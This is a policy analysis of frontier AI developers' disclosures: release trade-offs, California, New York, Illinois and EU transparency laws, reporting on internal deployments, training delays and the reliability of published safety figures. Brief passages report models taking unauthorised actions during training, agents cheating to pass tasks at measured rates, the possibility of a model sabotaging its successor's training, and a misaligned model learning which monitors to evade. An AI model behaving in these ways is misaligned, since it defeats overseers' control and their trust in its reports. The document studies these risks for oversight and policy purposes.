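These findings matter most for two items in the five-item test, the measured effects and who made the decision. At Google DeepMind, an outsider would struggle to tell who could have stopped a release. An outsider could not predict what xAI would do even after seeing an alarming test result. The Future of Life Institute also found no data on how well xAI's models can do AI research, so readers would lack evidence about one of the main dangers that Anthropic's policy covers.

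The grades predate some important disclosures. In August OpenAI made public that it was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities, Axios reported. OpenAI's September system card covered reasons and measurements much better than alternatives, since it did not state what the company would have given up by releasing a more easily monitored version.

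Google DeepMind published the error weights for its cyberattack filters, a more precise disclosure than Anthropic makes in its policy. A company can therefore explain one safeguard well and still leave its overall release decisions unclear. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that developers publish a risk report at least every six months, along with safety frameworks and system cards. Regular reports would make companies easier to compare, especially if each report included the alternatives the company considered.

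The Future of Life Institute does not score companies separately on disclosing trade-offs. Its indicators cover topics like dangerous-capability tests, how companies treat and govern risks, and whistleblower protection. None of their titles mentions benefits or rejected options. The reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers can see that Anthropic came first but can't tell how far its openness made up for weaker grades, such as its D+ on preparing for existential risks.

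Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores disclosures more directly. In the December 2025 edition, the *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a 1 on how it acquires training data, because the Claude 4 system card lists sources such as public web pages, paid contractors and users who had agreed to share their data. The score is for disclosing the methods, which a developer could describe in full without saying why it chose them or what it gave up by leaving other sources out.

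## What does the law make developers disclose?

Anthropic's promise to explain whether its models' benefits justify their risks is voluntary, and other developers have promised less. Some places now set a legal minimum for disclosure. California's rules took effect in January 2026, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect later, and the European Union has its own system. The three state laws require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to summarise what their assessments found. None requires them to explain publicly why they accepted the remaining risk, which options they rejected, or how much harmless use their safeguards block. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice do have to justify the remaining risk, but in a report to regulators rather than to the public.

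### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) archives the full text. The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including revenue from affiliated companies.

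A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal governance. The subject closest to explaining a release is "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy", but the developer only has to describe its procedure in advance. It could write that a committee reads the test results and votes, and never disclose why the committee approved a particular model.

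Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must, in addition, summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers can meet these requirements with a system card that contains all this information.

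These duties cover little of what people argued about when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The hidden limit on AI development work was arguably a general restriction on use, so Anthropic may have had to mention it, but not to explain why it hid it. The stricter cybersecurity classifier introduced in July changed what users could do without changing the underlying model. Whether that requires a new report depends partly on the developer, whose own framework defines when a model counts as substantially modified.

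The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the law further. It covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, and in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. An attack in which a criminal closely directs a model as a hacking tool seems to fall outside all three. The law therefore doesn't cover much of the trade-off in Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, even though that trade-off matters to programmers.

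The definition also sets a baseline for marginal risk by excluding information that people can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore leave out information found in a textbook, but not information available only from a rival's model. Anthropic's baseline for the flaw in Fable 5 included other AI models, which was more favorable to the company. A developer could still argue that its model did not "materially contribute" to a disaster that another model would have made possible anyway.

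Some information goes only to officials. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain either kind of report through a records request, though from 2027 the office will publish anonymised information about incidents once a year.

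Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a materially false statement, or breaks its own framework. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group.

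Because developers can be penalized for breaking their frameworks, the voluntary promises in them become enforceable. If a developer's framework promised to explain whether each model's benefits justified its risks, the attorney general could act when no explanation appeared. But this also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to promise less. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. SB 53 makes developers publicly justify only these changes and their redactions, not their decisions to release a model.

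### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois used California's law as a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both states' laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's and require developers to publish nearly the same things. Their rules on redaction and on confidential reports about internal use are also close to California's.

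New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed amendments in March that brought it into line with California's SB 53. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, a phrase that SB 53 doesn't include. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation can cost them $3 million.

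The amended Act creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services that may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could try to make large developers publish how many harmless requests their filters block, without waiting for a new law. A developer might object that the Act is about catastrophes, not inconvenience. The office could answer that nobody can judge a safeguard against catastrophe without knowing how many harmless requests it also blocks.

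Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must register with the state from January 2027, and their framework and audit duties start in January 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report.

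If a developer materially departs from the law's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework, the audit report must include "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale". For example, if a company's framework promised to run a biological-weapons filter on all traffic, but the company launched a model with the filter switched off for some users, the auditor would have to give the reason. The public could read it unless the company had grounds to redact it. Anthropic's classifiers missed some contractor traffic for almost a year, and an auditor might have found the gap sooner if the company's framework had promised to cover that traffic.

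This is the closest any of the state laws comes to requiring a published reason for a specific deployment decision, but it applies only to a developer that has broken the rules. A developer with a vague framework can make a bad decision that complies with the framework, and it would not have to explain why.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers more models than the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for developers. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They do most of this out of public view. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, but it gives its technical documentation to the European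 Commission's AI Office on request.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could begin to enforce them in August 2026. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

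A developer can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that it complies with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

Under the safety chapter, a developer sends the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk before putting it on the market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins the developer allowed. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold and how the developer decided to go ahead.

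Of the four regimes, only this one requires a developer to justify the risk of an ordinary release on its merits, but the public may see very little of that justification. Signatories publish a summarised version only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive material. California's system is roughly the reverse, since outsiders can read about the procedure but nobody, including the state, has a right to see the reasoning.

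### How the laws fare on the five-item test

The table shows what each regime requires for the five items that an outsider needs to judge a trade-off.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options considered | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Measured effects | Public summary of risk results | Public summary of risk results | Public summary of risk results, in machine-readable form | Risk results, to the AI Office |
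| Uncertainty | Not required | Not required | Not required | Safety margins and conditions that would undo the justification, to the AI Office |
| Reason for the choice | General procedure for deployment decisions | The same procedure, "in detail" | General procedure, plus the reason for any material breach | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, to the AI Office |
| Who decided | General governance practices | General governance practices | General governance practices, plus an audit of senior staff's authority | How the company decided, to the AI Office |

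No regime requires the rejected options. A developer that could have waited a month for a better filter can comply everywhere without mentioning it.

The measured effects are also one-sided, because all four regimes deal with risk and none requires developers to report how much useful work their safeguards prevent. This could distort developers' choices, since a stricter filter improves the risk results a company must report, but the company doesn't have to disclose how many nurses and programmers the filter blocks. Customers discourage overly strict filters by complaining or switching to a rival, and Anthropic's retraining of its biology classifier shows that developers respond. But commercial pressure is weakest for small groups of users, such as academic biologists, who may lose the most.

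### "Trust but verify"

The state laws rest on an argument about when to regulate. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues based their advice to California on the principle of "trust but verify", and SB 53's opening findings cite their report. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026), a guide to putting the principle into practice. The guide describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that a rule made too early may entrench a policy that doesn't work, while one made too late leaves people exposed to serious harm.

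SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies check what the companies report, and legislators use the findings to write better rules. Singer helped write both reports, so the second is not an independent endorsement of the first.

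The history of Anthropic's filters supports the worry about early rules, because later versions refused far fewer requests than the first prototype. A legislature that had based a rule on the prototype would have greatly overestimated how much less useful filters make a model. It might have given up on filters or forced developers to keep a bad one.

However, disclosure helps later legislators only if it covers the choices they will face. Suppose two developers both report a low biological risk, but one blocks 1% of legitimate biology questions to achieve this and the other blocks 40%. A legislature considering whether to make such filters compulsory would want to know how the first company managed it, but the summaries required by SB 53 would not reveal that the companies differed. Writing a good rule requires evidence about both how dangerous models are and the drawbacks of making them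 safer, but the law produces mostly the first kind.

The "verify" half is also weak in California. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom as saying the law "does a little, not enough".

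In September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing. One will require AI auditors to register, and the other lets the state accredit independent verification organisations. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), though an audit can help a company limit its legal liability. Ziosi and the other Carnegie contributors also want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

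### Is disclosure still enough?

Dario Amodei accepts the argument about timing but believes the period for gathering evidence is over. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) explains that Anthropic backed the California, New York and Illinois transparency laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly how the risks would appear or how to test for them. Detailed rules could have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Claude Mythos Preview has since shown that AI poses a serious cybersecurity risk, and Amodei expects biological risks, and perhaps serious risks from AI acting autonomously, to follow.

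Amodei now wants regulators to treat frontier models more like aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks.

Amodei's case against relying on disclosure alone is strong. Under SB 53, a developer could publish an accurate report of an alarming test result and release the model the same day. Disclosure prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and people at risk from a biological weapon can't protect themselves with the information in a system card. Amodei runs Anthropic, which already spends heavily on testing, so compulsory tests might burden its rivals more, but that wouldn't make his argument wrong.

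The evidence he cites is better at showing that a danger exists than at showing where to set the pass mark. Mythos Preview showed that a model can be very good at hacking, but not how many harmless requests a filter should block to contain that ability, or how much marginal risk a regulator should tolerate. A testing agency would face the same trade-offs as developers do now. If the public blamed the agency for disasters but not for lost benefits, it would tend to demand overly strict filters.

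A power to block would also create new decisions for outsiders to judge, and the government gave little public explanation for its June order against Fable 5. Amodei calls for protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. A duty to publish the options, evidence and reasons behind each order would be one such protection, but his essay's outline does not include it.

California may move in the same direction. On 18 November, Newsom released an expert group's recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under the recommendations, the state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are proposals, so SB 53 remains the law for now.

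### Cost and compelled speech

Industry groups object to the cost of complying with many different state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is almost no help in working out what a frontier developer spends on a transparency report.

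Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, also argues that inconsistent rules hurt smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That concern is reasonable for AI laws that apply to everyone, but it has less force here because the requirements for frameworks, risk summaries and audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The three state laws are also so similar that one set of documents could satisfy most of their requirements. Adding block rates would take little extra work where a developer already measures them, as Anthropic does.

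Compelled speech is a harder problem because the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to force people and companies to speak. Courts generally uphold laws that require factual, uncontroversial information about a product more readily than laws that require opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against part of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought these reports probably forced companies to express views on controversial questions.

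A similar challenge to AI disclosure would be strongest against a duty to explain why a risk is acceptable, because that is a judgement, whereas a filter's false-positive rate and the list of filters a company tested are facts. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by requiring companies to disclose their measurements and the options they tested, while leaving the explanation voluntary. Readers would then have to infer a company's values from its choice, as with the three filters in the first example, but they would have the figures to do so.

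### The fight over federal pre-emption

Under federal pre-emption, a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Its supporters want to spare companies from having to follow different rules in different states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, told the panel Keith covered that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments can guide Congress. His reasoning resembles that behind "trust but verify", applied to laws instead of companies.

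Federal attempts to override state AI laws have so far had limited success. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules. Neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's view that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law.

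The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees the same day. Large developers would have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). According to BillTrack50's summary, the largest would also need ongoing assessments by licensed verification organisations, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would give the federal government a version of the emergency power that Amodei wants, but it would not generally require models to pass a test before release.

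The original bill would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. This would have left states little room to fill the gaps in the five-item test. On 19 November, Trahan proposed replacing this with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, when supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

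Under a federal floor, a court would have to decide whether a state law requiring fuller disclosure of trade-offs was "more protective" than the federal law. For example, a law that made developers publish how often their filters block harmless requests would protect users from needless refusals, but it might also encourage developers to loosen the filters.

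## What should companies disclose about internal use and the pace of development?

Companies disclose most public information about a frontier model when they release it, which is too late for the risks of internal use. By then the model may have spent months writing training code, generating data and testing other models. If it had been sabotaging that work, or if someone had stolen its weights, the harm would have begun before the company published a system card. A disclosure duty tied to release also never applies if the company never releases the model, as may happen with Anthropic's Model 2.

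Months can pass between a model's first internal use and its general release. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, by Amodei's account in Tech Trenches, and has said that its staff used the model widely in the later stages of its development. A rule that required a report only at general release would have let the company disclose nothing until June, though it published test results earlier. State laws require companies to send officials summaries of the risk from internal use, but the public cannot request them.

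### What a report on internal use could contain

The laws also leave open what a company should say about its internal models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions for companies to answer. It counts a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining the systems that train them, whether or not the public can also use it. Claude Fable 5, which is publicly available, would count if Anthropic used it to build a successor. That seems right, since a model can tamper with its successor's training even if it is also on sale.

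| Category | Main items | What outsiders would learn | Risk of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the models relate to public ones and where they are stronger; scores on tests of AI research and programming; their share of the computing power that runs models inside the company | How dangerous the models could be, and how fast progress is | Rivals learn about research strategy and may speed up in response |
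| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | How far an accident or sabotage could spread | Rivals copy methods; high autonomy attracts criticism |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; attempts to defeat them; scores for misalignment and monitorability | Whether protections match the danger | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn what to evade |
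| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; which behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond | Whether anybody would notice and stop a dangerous use | Companies may avoid looking for problems that they would have to report |

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies handle most of these risks by publishing a general summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. This works well for safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses, which the company could fix without showing attackers how to exploit them. The approach is less suited to disclosing how companies use their computing power. If a company suddenly moved much of its computing to internal research, announcing the shift might push rivals to do the same, but a confidential report would leave the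 public unaware of one of the clearest signs that development was speeding up.

Another risk of governance reports is that a company could cite a rival's weaker rules as a reason not to improve its own. This would apply the marginal-risk argument to management instead of models.

For companies unwilling to answer everything, Charnock and colleagues pick four questions that they think offer a lot of benefit for little burden:

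- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety mitigations are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The short list omits the share of computing power and the length of time that models work alone, which would reveal more about pace than most of the items on the list. The question about human review comes closest to exposing a trade-off, because checking every change slows research, while skipping checks lets mistakes or sabotage through. But a percentage alone could mislead, so readers would need the totals as well. Suppose experts review 900 of 1,000 changes in one quarter and 900 of 3,000 in the next. The share falls from 90% to 30% although the experts review as many changes as before, and the number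 of unchecked changes rises from 100 to 2,100.

The full list also leaves out what a company gave up or considered doing instead. Anthropic has published some of the information needed for one such comparison. It tested Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before deploying it widely inside the company, and staff reported that the model made them four times as productive on average. If the staff were right, a longer test would have meant giving up a great deal of work. Readers don't know whether Anthropic considered testing for a week, or what that might have found.

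Outsiders may struggle to verify any of these answers. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little reason to mislead, since a written record can be used against them later. thezvi is more doubtful and doesn't see how to specify a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. Direct access to models helps with verification. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint assessment.

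### Reports on a schedule or before the decision

A company could put its answers in the system card it already writes, but that would tie them to a model's release, which is usually rushed. When a document can hold up a release, people will finish it quickly and perhaps badly, and safety researchers will drop more useful work to help. A report tied to release would also encourage the mistaken belief that a model is harmless until customers have it, and would miss research that isn't linked to a particular product.

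A report every three months avoids the launch-day rush and covers models that never reach the public. Charnock and colleagues propose one every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use changes significantly. The fixed schedule is easy to enforce. Requiring early reports as well would reveal important changes sooner, but it relies on the company to notice and admit them. A change might count as significant if it undermines the company's last published safety case, its structured argument that the system is safe enough. If nothing important has changed, the next report can be short.

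But a scheduled report may appear almost three months after the company began using a model, too late for anyone outside to influence that decision. In the meantime, the public has to rely on evidence about an older model. That is tolerable if progress is gradual and the company's protections would also be adequate for any model it might train in the next six months. Faster progress shortens that margin. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At double the speed, a six-month margin lasts three months, about as long as the interval between reports.

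Requiring publication before internal use would close this gap but bring back the rush. It would also be hard to apply to a model that the company keeps training and redeploying, with no obvious launch date.

Companies could instead assess the risks when they make a decision and publish the assessment later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, the first of which is that companies complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. If a company dated that assessment and published it a month or two later, readers could see what its leaders knew when they decided. Outsiders would still be unable to object in time, unless an evaluator or regulator saw the assessment first.

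### Speed as a trade-off

Choosing how fast to develop AI involves much the same trade-off as choosing when to release a model, but on a larger scale. Taking more time for safety delays the benefits and may mean losing a lead. The benefits are medical as well as commercial. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

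Holding back a release is different from slowing development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that a company can keep a model from the public while its capabilities keep growing internally. Delaying a release protects people from misuse by customers, but it doesn't stop the company from using the model to build a stronger one.

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signatures at launch. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text. The signatories warn that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They want the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately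 slow automated AI development, but they do not ask for a slowdown now.

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the statement. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, identify three implicit claims in it: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and an option to slow down is a good way to address the risk. Someone unsure about the first two can still support preparing that option. Disclosure would be part of the preparation, because a company is unlikely to keep to an agreed slowdown if it can't tell whether its rivals have slowed too.

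OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests after finding that GPT-6 Astra was extremely good at hacking, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that it had paused work in some training environments after its models took unauthorised actions, so that it could add real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes that isolate models under test. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams.

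Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the July statement for these pauses. The incidents are at least as likely to have caused them. Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, suggested that the companies act "proactively" next time.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The announcement also included a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to make later ones more capable, though alignment, safety and security work with the model can start immediately.

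### How six weeks can become two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added the delay to its model of how AI progress accelerates as AI takes over more AI research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the real figure is slightly higher.

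The estimate assumes that research continues while the training run waits, which is also what Anthropic says is happening on a smaller scale. A simple calculation with an invented figure shows why this matters so much. Suppose the new model would make researchers 6% faster than the best model they already have. If they go without it for 42 days, they lose about two and a half days of progress:

42 days × 0.06 = 2.5 days

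They keep the rest of their progress, and when training starts in January they can use any better methods they found in the meantime. The group's simulation is far more elaborate, but there too, losing six weeks of research is different from losing six weeks of help from a somewhat better model.

A waiting period has more effect because the company repeats it for every model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid automation, would delay AI that matches the best human AI researchers by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same model to estimate that superintelligence would be delayed by 37 days with a 14-day wait and by 126 days with a 60-day wait. They say the delays aren't longer because research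 continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Even the 60-day wait adds only about a third of a year in this model, so Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals fall well short of that target. Their agreement with Lifland only weakly confirms the result, because a mistaken assumption in the shared model would affect both. Lifland also stresses that his estimates for waiting periods are medians of very wide ranges.

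The median may understate the value of the six weeks if the delayed model would itself be the first with some dangerous capability, because that capability could then be postponed by close to the full six weeks. The simulation also measures when capabilities arrive and provides little information about how well prepared Anthropic will be. Stronger security before January would make the new model's weights harder to steal from the moment they exist, even if the delay did not postpone any dangerous capability.

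UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others are due to follow. Moving that many people might slow capabilities research more than the delayed training run does.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that if researchers keep finding better methods during a slowdown, a company can apply them all at once when the slowdown ends and return to nearly its old path. Somebody could also leak or steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues still think a temporary slowdown is usually worth having, provided the later burst of progress doesn't do more harm than the extra time did good.

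Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the two-to-three-day estimate, because Anthropic's next product could be weeks late and lose customers to a rival while more distant capabilities arrive almost on time. A company's losses from slowing down are therefore poor evidence of how much safer it has made anyone.

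### Figures that would let outsiders judge a slowdown

An outsider might ask whether the delay happened before asking how much it achieved. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check when training begins.

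Anthropic's account has some independent support. The company had already stated in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts on this basis that the company delayed something. But the prospectus gives the reason as protecting the weights from theft, while Amodei's essay adds alignment, and neither document shows how the company divided the time between the two.

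The table compares what Anthropic has disclosed about the delay with figures that would make it easier to judge.

| Question | Disclosed so far | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| When would training have started otherwise? | November, with an earlier mention of a delay in the prospectus | A dated schedule that an outside evaluator held before the change |
| What did the computing power do instead? | Smaller-scale research continued | The shares used for capabilities, safety and customers, before and during the delay |
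| How much did safety work grow? | Dozens of staff moved, with over 100 to follow | Total staff and computing power for safety, and how long the moves will last |
| What did the company complete? | Over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities addressed; separate computing clusters for sensitive models | Goals set at the start, tests completed and their results, and serious weaknesses that remain |
| How much later will capabilities arrive? | A start date at least six weeks later | Anthropic's own estimate, with a range, and a measure of progress before and after |

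The figures on computing power matter most, because a company could announce the same six-week delay in pretraining whether it gave the freed computing power to safety or to other capabilities research. Suppose it normally uses 60% of its computing power for capabilities research, including 20% for pretraining, and 10% for safety. If it gives the 20% to safety during the delay, capabilities research falls to 40% and safety rises to 30%. If it uses the 20% to train its existing models further, capabilities research stays at 60%.

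Counts of completed work also need context. If a company reports fixing 18,000 vulnerabilities, readers need to know how serious they were, how many remain and how many the company would have fixed without a delay. A list of planned tests, written before the delay and marked off afterwards, would be more informative than a count, even if it had far fewer items.

OpenAI has promised to publish its models' perplexity regularly to show whether progress has slowed. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. If it fell more slowly from one model to the next, that would suggest slower progress in pretraining. But companies calculate perplexity differently, and it misses improvements from later training. Larsen and colleagues add that a company could game it. For example, a model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could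 still be extremely capable. Outside auditors would probably notice such a crude trick, but they might have to read the training methods and data to catch a subtler one.

The 14-day wait needs a different kind of record because the company decides what counts as capabilities research. Work that makes a model better at finding faults in code, for example, could serve either safety or capabilities. Anthropic could log every use of the new model during the two weeks and publish the number of exemptions, with a short description of each type. METR or another evaluator could check a sample of the log. thezvi reports that embedded evaluators have not received quite the employee-like access that companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property, so Anthropic would need to state explicitly that evaluators may see the log.

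Rivals could exploit some of these figures if Anthropic published them too early. They could use a training schedule to predict when the next model will arrive, and a drop in computing for capabilities to decide when to press their advantage. Anthropic could avoid most of this by giving the schedule to an evaluator in advance and publishing it once the delay is over. It could publish its conditions for resuming training before it publishes the schedule, because they reveal less. If those conditions were public before January, outsiders could judge whether Anthropic had restarted training because the safety work was done or because a competitor was catching up.

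## When can a published safety measurement be trusted?

Publishing more figures helps outsiders only if the figures measure what readers think they measure. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup, launched a public tracker of how AI agents behave. One of its tests records how often agents cheat to pass a task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* adds a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

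A company choosing an agent might conclude that Astra will cheat less than Fable in its own work. To get from the figures to that conclusion, it has to assume six things:

1. The test measures cheating and not some other property.
2. The scenarios resemble the work that the company will give the agent.
3. Gray Swan tested the system that customers use, with the same filters, tools and settings.
4. The models behaved as they would have outside a test.
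5. The grader correctly identified cheating.
6. The difference between the models is too large to be chance.

### Does the test measure the named property?

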